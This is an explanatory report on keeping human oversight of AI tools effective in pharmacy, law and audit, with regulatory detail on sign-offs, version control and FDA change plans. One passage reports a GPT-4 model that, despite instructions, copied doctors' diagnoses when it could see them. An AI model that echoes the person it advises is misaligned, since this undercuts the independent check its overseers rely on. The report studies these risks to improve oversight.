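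Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the time the researchers measured them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would not help the pharmacy much, because its pharmacists use the checker every day and would have to manage without it at short notice if it failed.

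In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool sensibly turn their attention to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their own study was "hypothesis-generating", and cited aviation research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

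The hospital can follow this advice at little risk. On one day a month, the checker could hide its flags until the pharmacist has decided on each prescription, then show them before anything leaves the pharmacy. Without the flags, pharmacists would miss 60 of the 200 weekly errors, so they should catch about 70%. Twelve such days a year would include about 340 serious errors, enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points.

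### Judging first and showing sources

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgement in every case before seeing the system's answer. This leaves a useful record of what they would have done alone.

There is less evidence that judging first leads to better decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 American doctors to see the opinion of a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, compared with 75% for answers without AI. The difference between the two groups was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored at least as well as either group. However, the researchers did not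 plant errors in the model's advice, so the trial did not test whether judging first helps doctors catch them.

The model was also less independent than its designers intended. When it answered second, it could see the doctor's answer, although it had instructions to analyse the case by itself first. Amoei and colleagues report that in 58 sampled cases it repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital can avoid this by never sending the pharmacist's verdict to the model. It is harder to deal with cases where the model and the professional make the same mistake by coincidence. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which the AI sometimes matched a pathologist's wrong estimate and so reinforced it, an effect known as "false confirmation".

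Judging first would also take 333 hours a week, three times the present total, if the pharmacy spent two minutes of independent judgement on each of the 10,000 prescriptions. It could find the time for a short list of dangerous medicines and for the monthly practice days.

Showing the source of each claim takes much less effort. A "dose too high" flag could appear beside the patient's latest kidney result and the relevant line of the dosing table, so the pharmacist wouldn't have to look them up. But a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

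In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin disease. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

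When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The study didn't randomize these impressions, so the misleading citations may have come with the harder questions. Citations were still useful overall, because the AI was right far more often when a citation supported its answer.

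Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations. For the pharmacy, showing a dated test result would be safer than showing a written argument that the dose is wrong, because a pharmacist can compare the result with the patient's record.

### Making people stop and think

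The checker could also prompt the pharmacist to type a reason before accepting its advice. At 20 seconds each, typing reasons for 1,000 flags would take five and a half hours a week, and the pharmacist would soon type only "checked" for many of them. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which teaching medical students to pause and consider alternatives, a method called cognitive forcing, did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

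Prescribing software often asks for a reason only when the user overrides a warning, which makes agreement the easier choice. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, told the Science Media Centre that experts might already see agreeing with an AI as less risky than defending a decision to overrule it. If the pharmacy wants written reasons, it should ask for them for both accepting and rejecting a flag, and perhaps only for the dangerous medicines.

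The evidence is better for warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

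The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The colour of the light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families, so the light gave a second opinion as well as a prompt to think.

### Adding a second reader

A second reader helps only by catching errors that the first reader misses. Amoei and colleagues propose measuring how often this would happen before a hospital adopts a system. Clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, and both are wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If the mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% of 7.5%), but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

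Pharmacists working alone miss 30% of serious errors. If their mistakes were independent of the medication checker's, they would miss 12 of the 40 serious errors that it fails to flag each week. They actually miss 20, perhaps because some errors are hard for both people and software to catch, or because pharmacists search less carefully when they see no flag.

The shadow weeks before launch can show which explanation is right, because pharmacists worked without seeing flags then. If they found 28 of the 40 errors in those weeks, the drop to 20 suggests that they have relaxed, and more practice without flags might help. If they found only 20 then too, the errors are hard to find, and the pharmacy needs a reader with different strengths.

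Measuring precisely how often a clinician and a model make the same errors requires many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. By their calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The second reader may be another piece of software. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested automated reviewers on faults that researchers had planted in the work of clinical AI agents. Fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. A pharmacy could run a rule-based dose check alongside the medication checker, and this would probably catch more of the errors the checker misses than a second language model would.

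Language models are bad at detecting omissions. The best set-ups in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found between 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions from clinical notes, so an automated reviewer may miss a doctor's failure to prescribe something. People may also miss many errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor had an interest in that result, and some of the extra findings may have been false alarms.

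When the pharmacist and the software disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician working independently, since always siding with one party makes the other's check pointless. With 840 false alarms a week, the pharmacy could do this only for disagreements about dangerous medicines.

### Reading fewer prescriptions, or reading them later

The hospital could also spend the 75 hours reading fewer prescriptions for longer. At two minutes each, that is enough time for 2,250 prescriptions, a quarter of the unflagged ones. The table compares the options, assuming that a two-minute reading finds 90% of the serious errors in the prescriptions read. Each total includes the 33 hours and 160 corrections from flagged prescriptions.

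| Treatment of unflagged prescriptions | Hours a week | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on all 9,000 | 108 | 180 |
| 10 seconds on all 9,000, catching a fifth of the errors | 58 | 168 |
| Two minutes on a random quarter | 108 | 169 |
| Two minutes on the riskiest quarter, if it contains 30 of the 40 errors | 108 | 187 |

Random sampling helps measure how many errors get through, but it prevents few of them because three-quarters are in prescriptions that nobody reads. Reviewing the riskiest quarter works better than the 30-second check only if that quarter contains at least 23 of the 40 errors.

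The checker's scores are probably a poor guide to where those errors are, because it has already passed all 9,000 prescriptions. Simple facts from the record, such as insulin, a blood thinner, a young child or failing kidneys, would be a more independent guide. The pharmacy would also need to sample the other three-quarters to check whether they are as safe as it assumed. The law might not let it leave them unread.

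Another option is to let the system prepare the work and have a professional review it later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A supervising doctor later reads these beside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same rules.

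The supervisors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, compared with 80% for the early-career doctors' messages. Supervising took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, although the time for full consultations came from an earlier study.

A high acceptance rate proves little, because a supervisor who approved everything unread would reach 100%. More worryingly, independent doctors judged that the supervisors' edits had improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Some of this may reflect different preferences, since supervisors often shortened the notes or edited them for billing. They did consistently correct facts that g-AMIE had made up. But a hospital that assumed every edit was an improvement would have overestimated how much its supervisors helped.

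For the pharmacy, delayed review would suit repeat prescriptions that the patient doesn't need until the next day. A pharmacist could read them together in a quiet hour instead of between phone calls. Delayed review would not suit an urgent antibiotic, which may be on its way to the ward before anyone has checked it.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A hospital cannot assume that any of these designs will catch errors at the rate found in the experiments, because the rate depends on its own staff, software and workload. Almost all of the experiments involved doctors, so other professions have even more reason to run their own. A law firm could plant a citation to a made-up case in an AI-written draft, and an audit firm could plant a duplicate invoice, to see whether reviewers notice. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into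 X-rays of real bags.

The pharmacy would plant prescriptions with serious errors that the checker does not flag. Each should belong to an invented patient, so that the test cannot delay or alter anyone's treatment. The dispensing system should refuse to release these prescriptions whatever the pharmacist decides, because staff could overlook a note asking them to remove them. A named person should account for every planted prescription at the end of each day.

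If the pharmacy planted 50 errors in one week, the number of unflagged errors would rise from 40 to 90, and pharmacists might notice and search harder than usual, which would affect the result. Planting ten a week for five weeks would disturb the work less. Pharmacists should know that the tests happen but not when. Among 15 pharmacists, 50 errors come to about three each, which is far too few to judge anybody's performance, so managers should promise not to use the results that way.

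Suppose pharmacists catch 25 of the 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 50%, with a 95% range of about 36% to 64%. Of the 40 real errors that the checker misses each week, between 14 and 26 would therefore reach patients. The range for the catch rate is too wide to support claim 3 in the hospital's assurance case, that pharmacists find at least 45% of such errors. If the true rate is 50%, the pharmacy would need to plant about 385 errors to raise the lower end of the range to 45%, which would take nine months at ten a week. Several hospitals with the same checker could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, provided their pharmacists work in similar ways.

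The pharmacy should also plant false flags on some correct prescriptions to find out how often pharmacists make a harmful change because the checker suggested it.

Small tests are still good at detecting a large fall in the catch rate. If the pharmacy plants 50 errors every three months, it has roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25% between one round and the next, but only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a fall to 40%. The pharmacy should therefore also track how long pharmacists spend on each unflagged prescription, because a drop from 30 seconds to 10 would be obvious within a day.

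## Deciding who signs for the version and who signs for each output

When a pharmacist at the example hospital approves a prescription, the approval rests on two decisions. Weeks or months earlier, somebody decided that version 1 of the medication checker was good enough for the pharmacy. This is the release sign-off, in which a named person allows a version into use. The pharmacist then decides that the dose suits the patient and approves the prescription. This is the output sign-off, in which a professional accepts responsibility for one piece of work that the system helped to produce. Only the pharmacist's name appears on the prescription, so people can easily treat that signature as covering both decisions.

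### Why a careful pharmacist cannot make up for a bad version

Suppose the maker releases a version with a fault in how it reads kidney results. This version flags 120 of the 200 serious errors each week instead of 160, with the same 840 false alarms. If pharmacists still find half of the 80 errors it misses, they sign for the other 40, which reach patients. That is twice as many as with version 1.

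An individual pharmacist would struggle to notice the change. Each of the 15 pharmacists would see, on average, about 64 flags a week instead of 67, and 8 correct ones instead of 11. Numbers this small often vary by three through chance alone. Running the new version on the hospital's 1,200 past errors takes a day and would show the number flagged falling from 960 to 720.

To bring the weekly total back to 20, pharmacists would have to find 60 of the 80 unflagged errors. They would find more than 60 if they spent two minutes on each unflagged prescription, but that would take about 300 hours a week instead of 75, and nobody has told them the extra checking is needed.

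A release sign-off cannot replace the pharmacist's check of each prescription either. The person who approved the version reviewed its results on old prescriptions, and would not know that a patient mentioned this morning that she is pregnant.

Nobody signs for each prescription that the checker releases alone. Whoever signs for the version therefore accepts in advance the 31 or so serious errors a year that the hospital's limit allows, so that number should be on the form.

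### Who can know, stop and sign

A clinical safety officer is a clinician who oversees the safety work on a health IT system. In the example, the hospital's own officer decides on each version, and the medical director answers for the hospital as a whole.

| Who | What they can know | What they can stop | What they sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the foundation model | How the model has changed and when it will retire, but not how the checker uses it | The model, for every customer | A contract that promises fixed releases and notice of changes |
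| Product maker | The prompts, filters and data sources, and the version's test results, but not how this pharmacy works | A version, for every hospital | A statement that the version met its specification, with the safety case behind it |
| Hospital (medical director) | Its staffing, incidents and contracts | All use of the checker, including automatic releases | Acceptance of the remaining risk, and the staffing that the safety case assumes |
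| Clinical safety officer | How the version does on the hospital's own prescriptions, and which safety claims are open | A version, before or after it goes live | The release sign-off |
| Pharmacist | The patient's record, the prescription and the flag, but not what has changed in the software | One prescription, or the use of the checker on that shift | The output sign-off |

The model's supplier has the most control over the model but promises nothing about how it handles prescriptions. The maker of the prescription checker therefore has to test the model as part of the checker, and the hospital has to test the checker in its own pharmacy.

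The release form should record staffing levels because the safety case depends on them. If a manager later cuts the roster from 108 hours a week to 58, the sign-off no longer covers what the pharmacy is doing, and the manager should have to go back to the clinical safety officer.

### An update at two in the morning

Suppose a hospital's system installs updates automatically, and the maker sends one out at 2 a.m. Until the clinical safety officer arrives at 8.30, the night pharmacist signs prescriptions using a version that nobody at the hospital has approved. The pharmacist has no test results for that version, so working carefully cannot make up for the missing release sign-off.

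The simplest protection is a list of approved version numbers that only the clinical safety officer can edit. Version 1 stays in use until the officer adds the update to the list. This works only if the maker has also arranged with the foundation model's supplier to stay on a fixed release, because a model that changed while keeping the same name would still pass the version check.

Sometimes version 1 is no longer available, perhaps because its model has been retired. The hospital then has to run an unapproved version or switch the checker off, and switching it off is not obviously safer. Pharmacists would miss 60 serious errors a week without the checker, compared with 40 using the version with the kidney fault. But an unknown version could be much worse than that one, especially if a lack of flags led pharmacists to check less than they would with no checker.

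The hospital should decide in advance what to do if an unapproved version of the checker is running, because staff can't work that out at 2 a.m. with patients waiting. A reasonable rule is that automatic releases stop at once, every screen shows that the version is unapproved, and the pharmacist calls an on-call safety officer, who decides whether the flags stay on. The pharmacist should be able to switch the checker off without asking anyone. The system should also store the version number with each prescription, because an investigator may need it years later.

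### Lawyers sign for the document

Legal practice relies mostly on output sign-off. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two English cases in which lawyers put false material before a court. In one, a barrister still in training had signed a court document that cited five non-existent cases. She denied using AI tools, but accepted that she might have used AI-written summaries of search results without realising what they were. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

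The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. Lawyers have the same duty when they rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they do when they rely on a trainee's work.

This duty is the same whichever version of the software produced the research. It is enough to catch invented citations, because a lawyer can look up each case in a few minutes. It helps much less if the software leaves out a case that would have lost the argument, because nothing in the document points to the missing case. A faulty version could cause the same omission in many firms at once, and each lawyer would see only genuine cases.

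The court also said that managing partners and heads of chambers, who lead barristers' offices, must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone they are responsible for understands these duties. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the lawyers escaped contempt proceedings, but that courts in similar future hearings will ask whether leaders have fulfilled this responsibility. This still falls well short of a release sign-off, because a managing partner could train every lawyer in the firm without ever testing the research tool.

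In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) also leaves the lawyer responsible, but allows the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who checks a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts from a large set, and finds the summaries accurate, may not need to read the rest. In effect, the lawyer has given a small release sign-off that covers only the version tested, so a new model halfway through the contracts would call for another sample.

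### Auditors also certify the tool

Auditors cannot look up every answer, since some of their tools search all of a company's transactions for unusual ones. Large firms therefore certify the tool as well as reviewing its results. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, examined how the six largest firms do this. It found that a central team usually certifies any tool that many audits share and keeps the records. The audit teams remain responsible for the data they put in.

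Updates were a weak point. Firms generally recertified a tool when it changed, but most relied on the tool's owner to notice that a change was big enough to require recertification. Two firms asked owners to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years. A three-year limit suits a spreadsheet routine better than a language model, which may be retired before then. No firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. The firms described their processes in 2024 and may have improved them since.

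In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on "agentic" systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval to summarise board minutes doesn't extend to reviewing contracts. In the guidance's board minutes example, an auditor who wants to change a prewritten prompt can ask a central technical team whether the change is appropriate. This precaution makes sense because an edited prompt creates a version that nobody has certified.

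The FRC suggests recertifying a tool when an update "materially" alters its performance, but a firm often has to test the update to find out whether it did. It would be better to run a short standard test on every update and fully recertify the tool if the result is poor.

Firms usually cannot see a language model's training data or inner workings. The FRC does not forbid such models for that reason, but says this lack of visibility may affect how much testing a firm does. It also makes updates even more important, because test results describe only the version tested, whereas some understanding of why a tool worked might still apply after the model changes.

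In the FRC's view, good test results and well-trained staff may also justify a lighter human review. A strong release sign-off can then reduce reliance on the output sign-off. This is efficient, but it requires measuring what the lighter review still catches, and the six firms had no such measurement.

None of this changes who is ultimately responsible. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* notes that firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorised to sign audit reports, remain accountable for the audit and for their use of AI.

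### England's two clinical safety standards

England's health service comes closest to the division of work in the hospital's table. The DCB0129 standard covers makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current editions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. Makers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents up to date and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital then assesses the risks of using the system in its own setting.

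Some products have a further release decision. NHS England's safety group reviews the supplier's safety case and hazard log, then issues a "Clinical Authority to Release", according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The hazard log must let readers track updates by version or date. The documents must also be good enough for a hospital to make its own risk assessment, so central approval does not replace local approval.

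The standards apply to updates. Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* quotes a 2024 letter in which the minister for patient safety said that risk management must continue throughout a system's life, "including version upgrades". But the current editions predate products built on large language models. In 11 focus groups NHS England held in 2025, every group said AI governance was among the subjects missing from the standards. The standards also divide the work between makers and users of health IT. A company that rents out a general-purpose model is probably neither, so the maker of the medication checker has to take responsibility for a component it cannot inspect.

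The law behind the standards has become stricter. Since July 2025, health bodies "must comply" with information standards made under the new rules; previously they only had to "have regard to" them. Since 5 February 2026, these standards can also bind IT suppliers. The weaker duty still applies to the 2018 editions, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers. Its public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026.

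### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Agent Liability EU, an unofficial commentary, describes Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as a design duty: makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must build them so that people can oversee them while they are running. Under the article, overseers should also be able to guard against automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority and support are the demanding requirements. A night pharmacist who is not allowed to switch off the checker lacks authority, and one with ten seconds for each prescription has little support. The organisation's duties continue after installation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it must inform the provider and the authorities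 and suspend use if using the system may endanger people's health.

The EU postponed these duties through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. A medication checker that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification would probably fall under the later date. The wording on competence, authority and support did not change, so a hospital can already use it to write job descriptions.

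### The case for a named professional, and the crumple zone

The main argument for holding the pharmacist responsible is that the pharmacist sees both the output and the patient's record just before the medicine leaves the pharmacy. Personal responsibility also gives the pharmacist a reason to keep checking when the software flags nothing. A company's share of a future settlement is unlikely to motivate a busy pharmacist in the same way.

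The High Court's comparison with a trainee fits this view, but it is weaker for a system that can change suddenly. A supervisor learns over months which parts of a trainee's work need a second look, and that knowledge lasts because people change slowly, which licensing also relies on. An update can make a pharmacist's knowledge of the checker useless overnight, and the pharmacist may not hear about the update.

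Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the danger that the nearest human operator will be blamed for an accident despite having had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

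The version with the kidney fault would create a crumple zone in the pharmacy. Each of the 40 errors a week that reach patients would be on file as a pharmacist approving a wrong dose, so all 40 would look like carelessness, even though version 1 would have flagged 20 of them. An investigator could identify those 20 by running version 1 on the same 40 prescriptions, but only if the hospital has kept it in working order and recorded which version handled each case.

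*Ayinde* gives a small example of why such records matter. A paralegal at the law centre had sent an email that dismissed the invented cases as "cosmetic errors". Internal messages, which the earlier judge had not seen, later showed that the barrister had drafted the email and the supervising solicitor had told the paralegal to send it. The court concluded that the paralegal was not at fault in any way.

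### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the software

Researchers have used invented lawsuits to test whether people blame professionals more when software is involved. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five accounts. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of these included the system's error rates.

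In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every account. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the account mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, and participants knew how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is perfect until they are told its error rate.

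The medication checker's error rates would help considerably in defending a pharmacist who dismissed a flag from version 1, because most of that version's flags are false alarms. But a pharmacist who dismissed a flag from version 3 needs the rates for version 3, and nobody will have them unless the hospital measured them at the time.

The order of work also affects blame. A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case again, with an AI that had always flagged the scan correctly. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, almost 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the result and again afterwards.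 With 282 participants in two groups, the true difference could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading did not help the patient, though it did help the radiologist in court. A second reading may still catch errors in real practice, but the experiment did not test that.

Unlike real jurors, these participants read a short account alone, without witnesses or discussion. In England, judges decide nearly all negligence cases, and in Germany, courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore included 248 German doctors along with 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public. Everyone read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system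 had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Among the Americans, doctors who gave the unusual dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without. The AI's agreement therefore raised the score by 0.42 points with either dose. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found a similar pattern among 2,000 American adults. German doctors gave the AI's support more weight when the dose was unusual, with a difference of about three-quarters of a point. With the standard dose, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

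These effects are modest, and the average American rating was above the midpoint of the scale even for the least popular decision. But they all count against the professional who disagrees with the software. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious, and that patients then face extra tests and anxiety. In the pharmacy, ringing the doctor about all 840 false alarms to be safe would take 70 hours a week at five minutes a call. It would also undermine the purpose of the pharmacist's signature, because a reviewer who is afraid to overrule the checker adds little to it.

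### Sharing liability according to the cause

One reply to Elish is to share liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, argues that the law must address liability spread among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and health care organisations as systems become more autonomous.

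It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for the faults it can prevent with less work than the others than to simply divide the bill, which might leave each party hoping that another would do the checking. The maker or the hospital can find the kidney fault with a day's testing, whereas the pharmacists would need about 225 extra hours every week to make up for it, so whoever released the version should be responsible for faults of that kind. The pharmacist should be responsible for catching a pregnancy recorded this morning, because the pharmacist can see it in seconds and no test of the software would have revealed it.

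European law is placing more responsibility for updates on makers. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect introduced by an update it controls. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

An employer usually pays compensation for its staff's mistakes, but pharmacists also worry about the professional regulator, which can still discipline them individually. It would be unfair to treat every missed error as misconduct, because even with version 1 working as claimed, 20 serious errors a week reach patients, more than one for each of the 15 pharmacists. It would be fairer to judge pharmacists against what a careful colleague would have caught with the same flags, record and time, which the hospital can estimate using planted errors. If colleagues miss half of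 such errors, one more miss is very weak evidence that a pharmacist was careless. A pharmacist who approved 200 prescriptions in ten minutes has more to explain, but if the roster left no other way to finish the shift, the manager who wrote it is the one who should explain.

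## Getting future changes approved in advance

The maker of an AI system may need a regulator's permission to release a new version before a hospital can sign it off. In the United States, a maker generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The application is usually a 510(k), which must show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide these applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers, but the supplier of a foundation model used in a device may give only 60 days' notice before withdrawing the model.

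A predetermined change control plan lets a product's maker ask once for permission for several future changes. The FDA authorises the plan together with the product, and the maker can release each listed change without a new application as long as the change follows the plan. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

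### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance for AI products is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The FDA asks for the same three parts as in its December 2024 edition, which explains each in detail.

The description of modifications lists every planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the maker expects to make each change, whether software or a person will install it, and whether every site will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the description include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

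The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result, and install the update. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance. If a change fails the test, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. However, *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that the maker may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a file was corrupted, but a maker under pressure could find an excuse for almost any bad result. Hospitals should therefore ask how many attempts a version needed to pass.

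The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, if retraining reduced the checker's flags and a new filter hid minor warnings, pharmacists might see so few flags that they stop expecting errors.

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can treat the product as "adulterated and misbranded" and seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

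### What a plan may cover

Every change must keep the product within its intended use. In general, it must also keep to the patients and conditions for which the FDA authorised the product. Within those limits, the maker may plan to improve accuracy by retraining on the same kind of data, accept the same kind of input from new equipment, or improve results for a subgroup of the authorised patients. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented products, including these three:

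| Product | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and still catches nearly as many real emergencies | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Analysis of skin lesions by a doctor | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
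| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition at particular sites | The same retraining, if the maker has to judge it against a different reference standard |

In the alarm example, the maker retrained the model only to improve its accuracy, but the new version could also predict emergencies. The plan contained no test for predictions, so the maker cannot offer the new ability without applying again. This will probably happen often with foundation models, because a new one may have several abilities that the product maker did not ask for.

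### What users should learn

The FDA recommends telling users in the labelling that the product has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the product's current performance. It should leave out planned changes that the maker has not yet made, since readers could assume the product already has them. A public summary should cover the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will hear about updates.

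The agency also asks makers whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update, and whether they can decline the update. The example hospital needs both, because its list of approved versions is useless if the maker can replace version 1 without the hospital's agreement.

### How many products have a plan

In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the plans had a public list of changes and 83% had a public protocol, but only 72% had all the recommended elements. Of the plans whose public documents described how users would be notified, 70% relied at least partly on revised labelling or instructions, and 30% included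 writing to users directly. A busy pharmacist is unlikely to reread the instructions for a product that seems to work as before.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* had found plans for 34 of 870 radiology devices by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025. The public descriptions of the plans scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness, and scores ranged from 0 to 8. None stated how much drift would trigger retraining or provided for continuous performance monitoring. The confidential plans may be more specific, but a hospital choosing a product sees only the public version.

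Dabek and colleagues could not identify what keeps makers from using plans. One possible reason is that a maker has to predict its changes precisely enough for the FDA to assess them, perhaps years in advance. A plan that precise may cover too little to be worth writing.

### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's maker produced version 2 under a plan that the FDA had authorised with version 1. The new version adds a second neural network of a different type, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When lung capacity is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

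The maker ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 found 44.6% of the 83 cases of the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was correct on eight and version 1 on two.

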